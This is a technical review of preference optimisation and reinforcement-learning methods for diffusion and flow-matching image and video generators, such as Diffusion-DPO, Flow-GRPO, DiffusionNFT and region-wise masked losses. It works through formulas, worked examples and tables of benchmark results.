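To train their preference model, Liang and colleagues added equal noise to both images of a Pick-a-Pic pair and assumed that the preference order stayed the same, which is the assumption they had set out to avoid. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* addresses this by keeping only pairs in which the winner matches the prompt at least as well as the loser and isn't much less attractive, about 169,000 of 512,000 pairs. It then uses parts of the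 diffusion model itself as the preference model, since these can already process noisy images. Training was 10 to 28 times faster than with Diffusion-DPO.

Researchers have not agreed on which noise levels should get the most training. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*, derive a weighting that favours the middle of the denoising path. Zhu and colleagues take 80% of training steps from the noisiest 20% of the range. The best choice may well depend on the fault being corrected, since layout and detail form at different stages.

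### Pairs that go out of date

A fixed collection of image pairs shows the faults of the generators that made it. These are no longer the faults a model needs to unlearn once it has improved in training, or if it was better than those generators to begin with. Fu and colleagues' baselines hint at how much this matters. Ordinary fine-tuning on just the preferred images of Pick-a-Pic improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all five automatic scores and beat plain Diffusion-DPO on every one. The same fine-tuning made SDXL worse on all five, probably because the preferred images, which came from a mixture of models, were good examples for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but poor ones for SDXL, the stronger generator.

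The direct fix is to make new pairs during training. Zhu and colleagues did this in stages with Wan2.2, a newer video model. In the first stage, the current model generated two videos for each input, and a vision-language model fine-tuned on human choices picked the better one. After 300 iterations, the share of distorted videos had fallen from 14% to 7.5%.

The next stage paired each new video with one that people had already labelled. Nobody compared the two videos. The new one counted as the loser if the labelled video was a good example, and as the winner if the labelled video was a bad example. In a blind test of how well videos followed instructions, the model won 86 comparisons against its earlier version, lost 22 and tied 148. Distortion stayed at 7.5%.

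A final round on 50,000 fixed, human-labelled pairs then cut distortion to 5%. The stages ran one after another, so their gains don't show which kind of pair works best. But fixed pairs were still useful after training on fresh ones, perhaps because people noticed faults that the automatic ranker had missed. The whole sequence, including a later stage that made the model faster, took about 64,000 GPU-hours.

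Listwise training, by contrast, keeps the fixed images but gets more out of them. Pick-a-Pic often has several images for one prompt, and training on pairs ignores how they compare as a group. Wang and colleagues score all N images for a prompt with PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic's human choices. They convert the scores into shares that add up to 1 and subtract 1/N from each to get a weight w_i. The loss is

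loss = −Σ w_i·s_i + (λ/N)·Σ s_i²

where s_i is the improvement in denoising error on image i and λ now sets the strength of the penalty on large changes. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are about 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23, so the model should improve on the best image, get worse at the worst and leave the middle one almost alone.

The loss is lowest at s_i = N·w_i/(2λ), so the margin has a finite target, whereas the pairwise loss keeps falling as the margin widens. The squared term also discourages both improvements from drifting in the same direction. Improvements of −0.01 and −0.05 have the same difference as +0.02 and −0.02, but the squares of the first pair add up to more than three times as much.

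On Stable Diffusion 1.5, listwise training raised the GenEval score from 42% to 51%, while Diffusion-DPO reached 43%. Most of the benefit seems to come from identifying the best image in each group. A version that used only this information scored 0.78 on ImageReward, another automatic scorer, compared with 0.81 for the full method and 0.35 for Diffusion-DPO.

### Faults in the data

Likelihood displacement is a fault of the algorithm. It would occur even with perfect labels, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two images' likelihoods, and changing the update or the loss can repair it. Copying one label to every noise level is also an algorithmic choice. Staleness comes from the data, but an algorithm that generates new pairs can reduce it if a person or an automated system can rank them reliably.

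Other problems remain whichever loss function is used. When a person prefers one image for its layout and the other has better detail, the recorded choice doesn't include the reason. Filtering or asking people about layout and detail separately can remove such pairs, but no update rule can recover a reason that wasn't recorded. Many pairs also contain little to learn from. Du and colleagues had professional annotators label 9,788 pairs of generated videos, which took about ten days, and only 10.9% of the pairs had both a clear difference and a good winner.

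A further experiment compared models trained on two sets of 4,932 pairs each. One set contained annotated pairs, while each pair in the other consisted of a real video and a generated one, without annotation. Human evaluators preferred the visual quality of the model trained with real videos in 217 cases and that of the model trained on annotated pairs in 95. Training on annotated pairs also lowered four of six automatic scores below those of the untuned model. Real videos are a strong guide to what a well-made video looks like, but they don't show which of two well-made videos a user would choose.

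The data may also lack the skill that a developer wants to improve. These are the GenEval scores that Wang and colleagues report for SDXL, in per cent:

| Training on Pick-a-Pic | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 71.0 | 42.8 | 11.0 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 57.2 | 80.6 | 45.6 | 11.0 |
| SPO (step-wise) | 55.4 | 80.1 | 38.4 | 11.8 |
| Listwise | 59.2 | 82.6 | 39.7 | 13.5 |

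All three methods made SDXL much better at drawing both objects, but none improved their placement much. Each position score comes from 400 images, so a rise from 11% to 13.5% could be chance. Pick-a-Pic's annotators judged the general quality of whole images, and probably few of their choices depended on whether one object stood to the left of another. A developer would need many pairs in which the winner depends on the layout to teach placement this way.

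## Reinforcement learning against a reward

Training SDXL on Pick-a-Pic's preference pairs did little to improve where it places objects. But GenEval can check object positions in any image automatically, and reinforcement learning can use the results directly as a reward.

Like DPO, reinforcement learning has to work without the probability of a finished image, which nobody can compute. DDPO and DPOK did this by treating each denoising step as a decision about which slightly cleaner image comes next. The probability of a trajectory, the whole chain of images from pure noise to the finished picture, is easy to compute if the probability of each step is known.

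### Flow-GRPO step by step

Liu, Liu and colleagues obtain these step probabilities by adding noise to the normally deterministic sampler of a flow-matching model. For a step of size h, the random sampler computes

next image = x_t − h·[v + (σ²/2t)·n] + σ·√h·ε

where v is the network's velocity, ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and n = x_t + (1 − t)·v is the network's estimate of the noise already in the image. With σ = 0 this is the ordinary step. With a larger σ, the step removes some extra old noise and adds new noise. The extra removal lowers the variance of the noise by about σ²h, and the new noise adds σ²h back. At every noise level, the images therefore keep the distribution they had under the ordinary sampler, exactly so in the limit of small steps. The developers set σ = a·√(t/(1 − t)), which puts most of the randomness early in the run, and chose a = 0.7.

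A round of training then goes as follows:

1. Draw 24 images for one prompt with the random sampler and store every step.
2. Score the finished images.
3. Give each image an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. For every stored step, compute the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that produced it. Adjust the weights to raise this ratio when the advantage is positive and lower it when the advantage is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1, so one round can't change the model much.
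5. Subtract β times a KL penalty.

Because each step is Gaussian, its log-probability falls with the squared distance between the image that the sampler actually reached and the mean that the network set. Raising the probability of a step therefore pulls the mean towards wherever the random noise happened to take the image. The KL penalty also has a simple form, a weighted squared difference between the tuned and base velocities:

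KL per step = (h/2)·(σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ)²·‖v − v_base‖²

This penalty measures the divergence between trajectories. As Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, this is only an upper bound on the divergence between finished images. The penalty can therefore discourage a change in trajectory even when the images would stay the same.

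Liu, Liu and colleagues also cut the number of denoising steps during training from 40 to 10. The ten-step images have drifting colours and blurred details, but training ran more than four times faster and reached the same final reward. The update depends only on which images in a group are better than the others, and rough images are good enough for that comparison.

### Empty groups

Suppose that two of eight pictures of the cup and the umbrella are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct picture and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct picture gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. In general, if a share q of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − q)/q) and each failure gets −√(q/(1 − q)). A rare success therefore has a strong effect on training. For example, a single success among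 24 images gets +4.80, and each of the 23 failures gets −0.21.

If all eight pictures are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Zhang and Liu give the probability of this as (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate on the prompt and G is the group size.

| Success rate on the prompt | No success among 8 | No success among 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% |
| 1% | 92% | 79% |
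| 5% | 66% | 29% |
| 16% | 25% | 1.5% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but the chance rises slowly with group size. If the generator solves a prompt 1% of the time, a group needs 69 images to have an even chance of containing a success. Groups without a failure are as uninformative as groups without a success, so for a prompt with a 99% success rate, 79% of groups of 24 are also uninformative.

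Flow-GRPO gives partial credit for the right objects, so the generator can still learn something from a group with no fully correct picture, but it can't learn an all-or-nothing criterion such as the objects' arrangement from that group. Suppose that two of the eight pictures contain both objects, none has the cup on the left, and the other six all earn the same lower reward. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between partial and full success, so the two pictures each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been fully correct. The update makes the generator more likely to draw both objects, but it gives no information about which side the cup belongs on and may even reinforce the wrong arrangement in those two pictures.

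Liu, Liu and colleagues weighted the training prompts towards skills the base model did badly on. For every seven prompts on position, they used five on counting, three on attribute binding, one on colours, one on two objects and none on single objects. This gives difficult skills more groups, and so more chances to succeed, but it doesn't change the chance of success on any one prompt.

### Noise the network can't change

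When every attempt at a prompt fails, more varied attempts would help. A language model can learn to produce them because its network outputs a probability for every possible next word, and training can spread those probabilities more evenly. Zhang and Liu observe that a flow-matching model trained with GRPO can't learn this, because its network sets only the mean of each step. The standard deviation is σ√h, which doesn't depend on the network's output, and the starting noise always comes from the same Gaussian distribution. Training can change where the trajectories lead, but the network can't increase the noise to search more widely on a prompt where all of them fail.

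This doesn't keep the variety of the finished images constant, because the network still determines which image each noise sample becomes. Training often makes the network turn many different noise samples into nearly the same image.

The developer therefore has to choose the amount of exploration in advance. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on text rendering, learning was slow at a noise level of a = 0.1 and much faster at 0.7, with no further benefit at 1.0. Noise levels much higher than 1.0 ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed. They also mention a speech-generation project in which the network predicted the variance as well as the mean, but this required retraining the pre-trained model.

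### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu, Liu and colleagues trained separate versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for composition, text rendering and human preference. These are their scores for the first two, in per cent:

| Test | Base model | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 63 | 95 |
| GenEval, position | 24 | 99 |
| GenEval, counting | 50 | 95 |
| GenEval, attribute binding | 52 | 86 |
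| GenEval-style prompts, 20 object types absent from training | 64 | 90 |
| Counting five or six objects after training on two to four | 13 | 48 |
| Text rendering | 59 | 92 |

The model improved on 20 new object types and on counts larger than those in training, so it learned more than the training prompts. But its gain in counting shrank quickly outside the training range.

The text score is an average of 1 − (edits needed)/(letters requested), with a minimum of zero, rather than the share of signs spelled correctly. A sign that reads "UMBRELA" instead of "UMBRELLA" scores 0.875. Because the reward is graded, the generator can still learn to spell better from a group in which every sign has a mistake.

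In the same study, Flow-GRPO did clearly better than DPO and supervised fine-tuning on composition and human preference, even when those methods also trained on fresh samples. DPO on fresh samples came second.

Training on a reward mainly improved what that reward measured. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the released Flow-GRPO models on one another's tasks. The model trained on GenEval scored 0.66 on text rendering, not far above the base model's 0.59. The model trained on PickScore raised its PickScore from 22.34 to 23.50, but its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

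Later methods score slightly higher on GenEval. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) lists 0.97 for TempFlow-GRPO, a variant of Flow-GRPO, after 3,800 training steps, against 0.95 for Flow-GRPO after 5,600. These scores depend on the training settings. When *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) used the same group size and number of updates per round for every method, Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 after 4,800 steps and TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.94 after 3,000. Because the scores are so close to the maximum of 1, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is weak evidence that one algorithm is better than another. The difference in speed is much larger, with TempFlow-GRPO taking about a third fewer steps in both comparisons.

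### Sending the gradient back through the sampler

If the reward is a neural network, a developer can compute a gradient that shows how to change each pixel of the finished image to raise the score. Backpropagation then carries this gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. The gradient has a value for every pixel, whereas GRPO uses a single number per image.

Backpropagating a reward through the generator's steps requires a reward that changes smoothly with the image. This rules out a person's choice and GenEval's yes-or-no check of whether one box lies to the left of another. Long chains of steps are also a problem, because training has to keep every step's intermediate results in memory and each step rescales the gradient. If every step enlarged the gradient by a fifth, it would be almost 1,500 times larger after 40 steps. Zheng and colleagues note that, for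 these reasons, such methods can tune only the low-noise steps. DRaFT, one of the best known, trains the last few. That should suit texture and lighting better than layout, which the generator has mostly determined by then.

In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) measured how well tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium followed prompts on OneIG-Bench, a benchmark that was not part of the reward. When they used the reward's gradient only at the finished image and trained every sampling step in that same direction, the score peaked at 83.7. When they backpropagated the gradient through the sampling steps, the score peaked at 68.8, below Flow-GRPO's 79.6. The reward model's gradient was therefore useful, and backpropagating it through the sampler caused the damage. This was a side experiment in a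 paper about a competing method, so it may not show backpropagation at its best.

Adjoint matching is a more careful way to use the gradient. It treats tuning as steering the sampler and solves an equation backwards along each trajectory. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reports that this can take a lot of compute for large models, because an accurate solution needs finer steps.

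### The whole run as one action

McAllister and colleagues' method does not need the reward's gradient. It generates two images from the same starting noise, adding a small amount of random noise along the way so that they differ slightly. Subtracting one image from the other gives Δx, and subtracting their rewards in the same order gives ΔR. The product ΔR·Δx always points from the worse image towards the better one. Training then shifts the velocity at every step of both trajectories in that direction. The method treats the entire sampling run as one action with one outcome.

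Flow-GRPO's updates are much noisier. When a trajectory ends in a good image, Flow-GRPO reinforces the random change made at every step, including changes that made the image worse. McAllister and colleagues estimate that close to half of these individual updates may lower the reward. The errors cancel out on average, but they slow training and let the style drift. Their alternative assumes that a change to a half-denoised image will carry through to the finished one. They acknowledge that this can fail in principle but expect it to hold well enough in practice.

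The reward combined PickScore with a vision-language model's judgement of prompt match. In GPU time, the method reached a given score 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO when both used 40 sampling steps, and five times faster than Flow-GRPO's ten-step version. It also peaked at 84.3 on OneIG-Bench, compared with 79.6 for Flow-GRPO, and did not develop the grid-like artifacts that appeared in long Flow-GRPO runs without a KL penalty. However, much of the gain in final quality came from a better random sampler, since Flow-GRPO peaked at 82.9 with that sampler and no other change.

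The method learns quickly enough that it doesn't need a reward model. One of the researchers compared 3,200 pairs of newly generated images over about four hours, and the generator trained on those choices as they came in. The evidence that this worked consists of a few sample images.

The design that makes the method efficient may also weaken its training signal for layout. Two images that share their starting noise usually share their layout, so in most pairs for the cup and umbrella, both images would be right or both would be wrong. ΔR would then reflect differences other than layout, or be zero. The main experiments did not use GenEval's checks as a reward, so they don't show how serious this problem is.

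### Learning on the forward process

DiffusionNFT, the method of Zheng and colleagues, ignores the sampler's path altogether. It takes the finished images, adds noise to them as in pre-training, and trains the network to estimate the velocity. A plain version of this would imitate good and bad images alike, so the method turns each reward into a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means average for the group, and uses it to weight two errors:

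loss = r·‖v − target‖² + (1 − r)·‖(2·v_old − v) − target‖²

Here v_old is the velocity from the copy of the model that generated the images, and the target is noise − x_0 as before. This is the loss with the method's strength setting at 1. The term 2·v_old − v is the reflection of v through v_old.

A simplified example replaces the image with a single number, with v_old = 0 and a target of 1. A good image (r = 1) pulls v to 1. A bad image (r = 0) pulls −v to 1, which pushes v to −1. An average image (r = 0.5) leaves v at 0. The loss in this example is lowest at v = 2r − 1, so the push away from a bad image stops at −1, whereas the Diffusion-DPO loss has no such stopping point.

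DiffusionNFT needs no step probabilities, so developers can generate the images with any sampler and don't have to store trajectories. Zheng and colleagues also trained without classifier-free guidance, which saves a second run of the network at every step. Their model went from 0.24 to 0.98 on GenEval in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The low starting score exaggerates the improvement, since turning on guidance alone lifts the untuned model to 0.63. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in running time.

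The method also combines rewards well. A single model trained on five rewards scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text rendering and 23.80 on PickScore, close to or better than three Flow-GRPO models that each specialised in one of these. It is less clearly an improvement in stability. Rewards collapsed almost at once without the second error term, and training also collapsed when the newest weights always generated the images. Generating the images with a copy that lags behind the weights in training prevented the second collapse.

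*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why the forward process is enough. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, tuning has changed which finished images are likely, but a given image still turns into noise exactly as it did in pre-training. The paper's method, RAM, can therefore score an image once and reuse it with many samples of noise. RAM reached Flow-GRPO's best reward in 50 times fewer training steps on GenEval, 48 times fewer on text rendering and 34 times fewer on PickScore. To save compute, it leaves out one term of the exact gradient, so in general it only approximates the optimum.

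Other papers report similar speeds. *MEND* (2026) reached a PickScore of 23.70 after 100 updates, slightly above the 23.52 that Flow-GRPO reached after about 4,000.

A faster climb can still end in a worse place. Passaro and colleagues compared models at the point where each first scored about 0.95 on GenEval, using a measure of how much the images for one prompt differ from one another:

| Method | Speed relative to Flow-GRPO | Diversity at GenEval 0.95 |
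|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 0.302 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1 | 0.155 |
| DiffusionNFT | 24 | 0.109 |
| RAM, strongest penalty that still reached 0.95 | 44 | 0.184 |
| RAM with a diversity bonus | 40 | 0.218 |

The last row is one version of Passaro and colleagues' method, which adds a bonus to an image's advantage for differing from the others in its group. DiffusionNFT and RAM were both faster than Flow-GRPO, but DiffusionNFT lost more diversity than Flow-GRPO and RAM lost slightly less. Even the best of these models lost more than a quarter of the original diversity.

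These faster methods still can't learn from a group in which every image gets the same reward. In DiffusionNFT, r is then 0.5 for every image, and the loss is lowest when v equals v_old. In the finite-difference method, ΔR is zero. But faster updates let a developer work through more groups in a day, so a rare success turns up sooner.

### Comparing images instead of scoring them

When the reward comes from a model of human taste, the standardisation in GRPO can also amplify that model's errors. Four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four nearly identical images with scores of 0.700, 0.702, 0.704 and 0.706 get exactly the same advantages, although gaps that small may be just error in the reward model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO* and regard it as a root cause of reward hacking, in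 which scores rise while the images get worse.

One proposed remedy replaces the scores in Flow-GRPO with comparisons and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. A judge model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A group of eight images therefore requires 28 comparisons instead of eight scores.

Win rates alone don't remove the amplification. If the judge must pick a winner in every pair and chooses consistently, the win rates of eight nearly identical images still run from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The method helps only if the judge is more reliable at choosing between two similar images than a reward model is at scoring them separately. This seems plausible, and Wang, Li and colleagues argue for it.

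They tested it on FLUX.1-dev, an open flow-matching model, using 5,000 training prompts and their own benchmark, UniGenBench, on which the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the images. The untuned model scored 61.3. Training on scores from UnifiedReward, the best of the ordinary reward models they tried, raised this to 63.6, and training on win rates raised it to 69.5. Image quality also improved on three automatic scorers not used in training, and the images avoided the unnaturally dark style that UnifiedReward's scores had encouraged. However, the pairwise judge was a different model from UnifiedReward, one that reasons before it answers, so some of the improvement may come from a better judge rather than from comparing images in pairs.

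Pref-GRPO changes the reward but not how the generator learns from it, and mainly improves stability and final quality. It barely improved placement on T2I-CompBench, another benchmark of composition, where FLUX.1-dev's score for two-dimensional spatial relations, such as left and right, rose from 28.0 to 28.9. Flow-GRPO, with GenEval's position checks as the reward, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 28.5 to 54.5 on the corresponding test in that benchmark's extended version. The base models differ, but they started from almost the same score, so the difference in rewards more likely explains Flow-GRPO's larger gain.

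## Preferences for regions of an image and segments of a video

Preference pairs and rewards usually provide one judgement of a whole image or video. If an image is good except for a malformed hand, that judgement carries little information about the hand. Some methods therefore compare or weight parts of an image or video separately, which is known as region-wise preference optimisation.

### A hand that covers 2% of the image

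Two images show a woman holding an umbrella. People prefer the first because her hand has five fingers, while in the second it has six. The hand covers 2% of each image. Diffusion-DPO trains on the difference between the two images' improvements in denoising error, each averaged over the whole image. If an update widens this difference by 0.1 within the hand and changes nothing elsewhere, the averaged difference is only 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. With k = 50, as in the earlier example, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644.

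In practice, something elsewhere nearly always changes too, because two images that started from separate noise also differ in pose, background and lighting. If the same update narrows the difference by 0.01 over the other 98% of the picture, the total is

0.002 − 0.0098 = −0.0078

and the loss rises to 0.907. The update improved the very thing that decided the preference, and training would still try to undo it.

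A masked loss averages the error over the region of interest alone. Let e_i be the model's squared error at element i of the compressed image or video, N the number of elements, and M_i a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The two kinds of error are

global error = (1/N)·Σ e_i

local error = Σ M_i·e_i / Σ M_i

Each gives its own improvement over the base model, s for the global error and s_M for the local one, and each improvement goes into the same pair loss:

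global loss = −log σ( k·[s(x_w) − s(x_l)] )

local loss = −log σ( k·[s_M(x_w) − s_M(x_l)] )

For the hand, the local difference is 0.1, and the local loss falls to 0.007 regardless of the background. Dividing by the mask's area matters as much as the mask itself. Masking out the background but still dividing by N would give a difference of only 0.002, which is 50 times smaller. Dividing by the area also makes a small hand count as much as a large torso with the same average error.

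The local loss does not constrain the rest of the image, so developers usually combine it with the global loss. Others keep a single loss and give the region more weight. The two approaches differ greatly when the region is small. The table shows the region's share of the total weight at the start of training.

| Weighting | Region covers 2% | Region covers 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Global loss only | 2% | 20% |
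| Weight 1 inside, 0.5 outside | 4% | 33% |
| Weight 11 inside, 1 outside | 18% | 73% |
| Global and local losses, half each | 51% | 60% |

*PhysInsert* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the half-and-half version for a video generator that inserts an object from a photograph into existing footage. Typical failures, such as a mug that floats unsupported or a ball that sinks through the ground, occur mostly around the inserted object. For each input, the generator produced five clips. A vision-language model ranked them twice for geometry, lighting and physical interaction, with the clips shown in a different order each time. If the two rankings agreed, the best and worst clips became a training pair, which gave 13,000 pairs in total. The mask was the region where the system had planned to place the object.

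The comparison below, on 100 test cases, kept the data, the starting model and the other training settings fixed.

| Training | Physical rules | Physical common sense | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 0.75 | 4.09 | 0.494 |
| Global loss | 0.73 | 4.10 | 0.528 |
| Global and local losses | 0.86 | 4.17 | 0.531 |

Global training produced nearly all of the improvement in appearance and none of the improvement in physics. The scores come from automatic judges and the test set is small, but this pattern is expected from the arithmetic, because a preference for better-looking video applies to every part of the frame, whereas a physical error such as a floating mug occurs in only one place.

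### Damaged copies of good material

A masked loss requires a label for the region that decided the preference, and people who compare whole images don't record one. Developers can instead damage part of a good image or video and use the damaged copy as the rejected example. They then know exactly where the fault is.

LocalDPO, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, builds preference pairs from real videos. It chooses regions of space and time at random, has a frozen video model regenerate them, and treats the original as the preferred video, so no one has to label anything. In *GenLPO*, Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested it as a baseline on two generators of driving footage, MagicDrive-V2 and UniMLVG. They measured the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which is lower when the statistics of generated videos are closer to those of real ones. On MagicDrive-V2, LocalDPO reduced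 FVD from 94.8 to 87.1, while DPO on whole videos reduced it to 91.1. On UniMLVG, LocalDPO reduced it from 36.1 to 34.1, and DPO on whole videos to 35.0. Both methods used real videos as the preferred examples, so LocalDPO's advantage comes from how it built and weighted the rejected ones.

The same idea works for anatomy. In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) began with generated images of people and had annotators discard any with implausible bodies. The researchers then damaged the remaining images. They either told an inpainting model to redraw a hand or face with a particular mistake, or used a program to alter the figure's skeleton and a generator to redraw the picture from it. Eleven annotators checked about 25,000 candidate pairs of original and damaged images and kept 10,652. The two images in a pair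 were almost identical outside the damaged regions, with a structural similarity of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.53 inside them.

To test how much the construction of pairs matters, Li and colleagues trained on sets of pairs built in different ways. The sets had the same prompts and the same five-figure number of pairs, and all training used the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss, which has no mask. A vision-language model then checked images generated from 500 new prompts for anatomical errors.

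| Training pairs | Images with errors, FLUX.1-dev | Images with errors, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 41.7% | 87.3% |
| Two separate images, ranked by a reward | 41.5% | 82.3% |
| Best and worst of a larger group | 37.1% | 80.4% |
| Real photographs and damaged copies | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Generated images and damaged copies | 29.3% | 77.5% |

On FLUX.1-dev, training on ordinary ranked pairs hardly reduced errors, while training on pairs with local damage removed almost a third of them. Adding a mask to the loss, with weight 11 inside the damaged region and 1 outside, had a much smaller effect, lowering the error rate from 29.3% to 28.3%.

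This is probably because closely matched pairs already remove most of what a mask would remove. Where two images are the same, the model's errors on them are nearly the same too, so they mostly cancel when the loss subtracts one from the other. The remaining difference comes from the damaged hand. In the umbrella example, the −0.0098 from the background would largely disappear. A mask is more useful when the two images differ everywhere, as the clips in *PhysInsert* can.

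It is less clear why generated images worked better than photographs as the preferred examples. Li and colleagues suggest that pairs are most useful when they resemble the generator's own output. But in the experiment by Du and colleagues described earlier, real videos worked better than generated ones, so which kind works better may depend on the generator and the fault.

Local pairs had a side effect. With the ordinary loss, FLUX.1-dev's score on HPSv3, an automatic measure of general image quality, fell from 10.31 to 9.68. The mask barely helped, bringing it to 9.72. The ordinary loss rewards an ever larger gap between the two images, so Li and colleagues replaced it with

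loss = (gap − 0.01)²

where the gap is the weighted difference in improvement. Training now has a point at which the gap is large enough. With this loss and the mask together, HPSv3 was 10.36 and the error rate 28.9%. With this loss but no mask, quality was just as good but 33.7% of images had errors. The mask therefore mattered more once the gap had a limit.

Human raters also saw an improvement, finding errors in 45.2% of images from the untuned FLUX.1-dev model and 26.8% of those from the tuned one. On SDXL, the rate fell only from 97.5% to 85.7%. Li and colleagues observe that when the untuned model badly mangles a large part of a body, tuning may separate some fused fingers but often can't produce a plausible figure. They write that the method requires "a minimally plausible anatomical foundation" from the base model.

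### Faults in the generator's own output

Random or invented damage may not resemble the mistakes a generator makes. Kuang and colleagues' method, GenLPO, is designed to find those mistakes directly. It applies to driving world models, which generate video from the six cameras on a car. Besides a prompt, these models receive a road map, the camera positions and a three-dimensional box for each vehicle and pedestrian. The inputs come from real drives, so the generated video can be compared with real video of the same scene.

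One round of the method has five steps:

1. Generate a video from the inputs that belong to a real one.
2. Run an object detector on both. An object is at fault if the detector finds it at its box in the real video but not in the generated one.
3. Check the static surroundings. Depth and camera movement together determine how a wall or kerb should shift between frames. Regions where the generated video departs further from this than the real video does are at fault.
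4. Copy the faulty regions from the generated video into the real one, and run the checks again to confirm that the fault is still there. The real video is the preferred example and the patched copy the rejected one.
5. Train on these pairs with global and local losses, then start again with the updated generator.

The detector's distance tolerances distinguish missing objects from misplaced ones. If the detector finds a car 1.6 metres from the centre of the box where it should be, the car counts as present at the 2-metre and 4-metre tolerances but not at 0.5 or 1 metre, so it is misplaced. The mask covers both that box and the place where the car is. If the detector finds no car within 4 metres, the car is missing, and the mask covers the empty box.

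GenLPO also adds to the loss the ordinary training error on the preferred video, computed both inside the mask and over the whole frame. Du and colleagues used the same safeguard against likelihood displacement.

Kuang and colleagues added the components one at a time on MagicDrive-V2:

| Version | FVD | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 94.8 | 17.7 |
| Object faults only | 87.7 | 18.0 |
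| With geometric faults | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| With the generator's own faulty content | 81.4 | 18.2 |
| With new pairs after each round | 78.2 | 18.4 |

The detection score measures how accurately a detector not used in training finds the requested objects in the generated video. In the versions before the fourth, the rejected videos contained patches regenerated as in LocalDPO, but in faulty regions instead of random ones. Targeting only object faults gave an FVD of 87.7, no better than LocalDPO's 87.1, though the detection score was slightly higher. The FVD was better than LocalDPO's only when the method also targeted geometric faults, which can occur anywhere in the static scene.

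Object placement barely improved, even though the method located the misplaced cars, masked them and trained on a correct example of each. The average position error of the objects that a detector found fell from 85.3 to 83.7 centimetres on MagicDrive-V2 and from 86.6 to 84.5 centimetres on UniMLVG. The videos did look more like real footage, with FVD down by 17.5% and 18.8% respectively.

### Spreading one score over the image

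Reinforcement learning usually has no damaged copy to compare with, only a reward for each finished image. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What Matters*, keep the single reward but distribute it unevenly. In their method, ViPO, a pretrained vision network called DINOv2 divides the image into patches and describes each with a list of numbers. A principal component analysis finds the three main directions in which the patches differ, and from these the method builds a map, M, that tends to be high on the main subject and low on plain background. GRPO computes its advantage A for the image as usual. Each location p then receives

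A(p) = M(p)·A

If an image has an advantage of +1.2, a face with M = 1.5 gets +1.8 and a patch of sky with M = 0.5 gets +0.6.

The map shows which parts of an image stand out, not which parts contributed to the score. If the rest of the picture is good enough to beat the group's average, A is positive everywhere, including on the malformed hand. Because hands belong to the main subject, ViPO may reinforce the sixth finger more strongly than ordinary GRPO would. Ni and colleagues deliberately kept the same sign across the whole image, because mixed signs could send conflicting updates to one object. This helps stability, but the method can't reward a picture and penalise its hand at the same time.

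Ni and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1, a model of human preferences, as the reward. They compared ViPO with DanceGRPO and with a version of ViPO whose map was 1 everywhere.

| Training | HPSv2.1 (the reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.312 | 22.70 | 1.15 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.320 | 22.60 | 1.04 |
| ViPO | 0.332 | 22.83 | 1.19 |
| ViPO with a uniform map | 0.304 | 22.20 | 0.95 |

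ViPO did best on all three measures, including the two it wasn't trained on. The last row is puzzling, because a uniform map should make ViPO equivalent to ordinary GRPO. Yet on the reward used for training, the result was worse than DanceGRPO and even worse than no training. Ni and colleagues attribute this to extra variance from calculating the update separately at each location.

In another test, they smoothed the map with different amounts of blur. The HPSv2.1 score was 0.333 with no blur and 0.332 with the standard amount, but only 0.306 with half the standard amount. There is no obvious reason why a little blur should hurt training when none and more are both fine. If results can vary this much from run to run, ViPO's lead of 0.012 over DanceGRPO could be partly luck.

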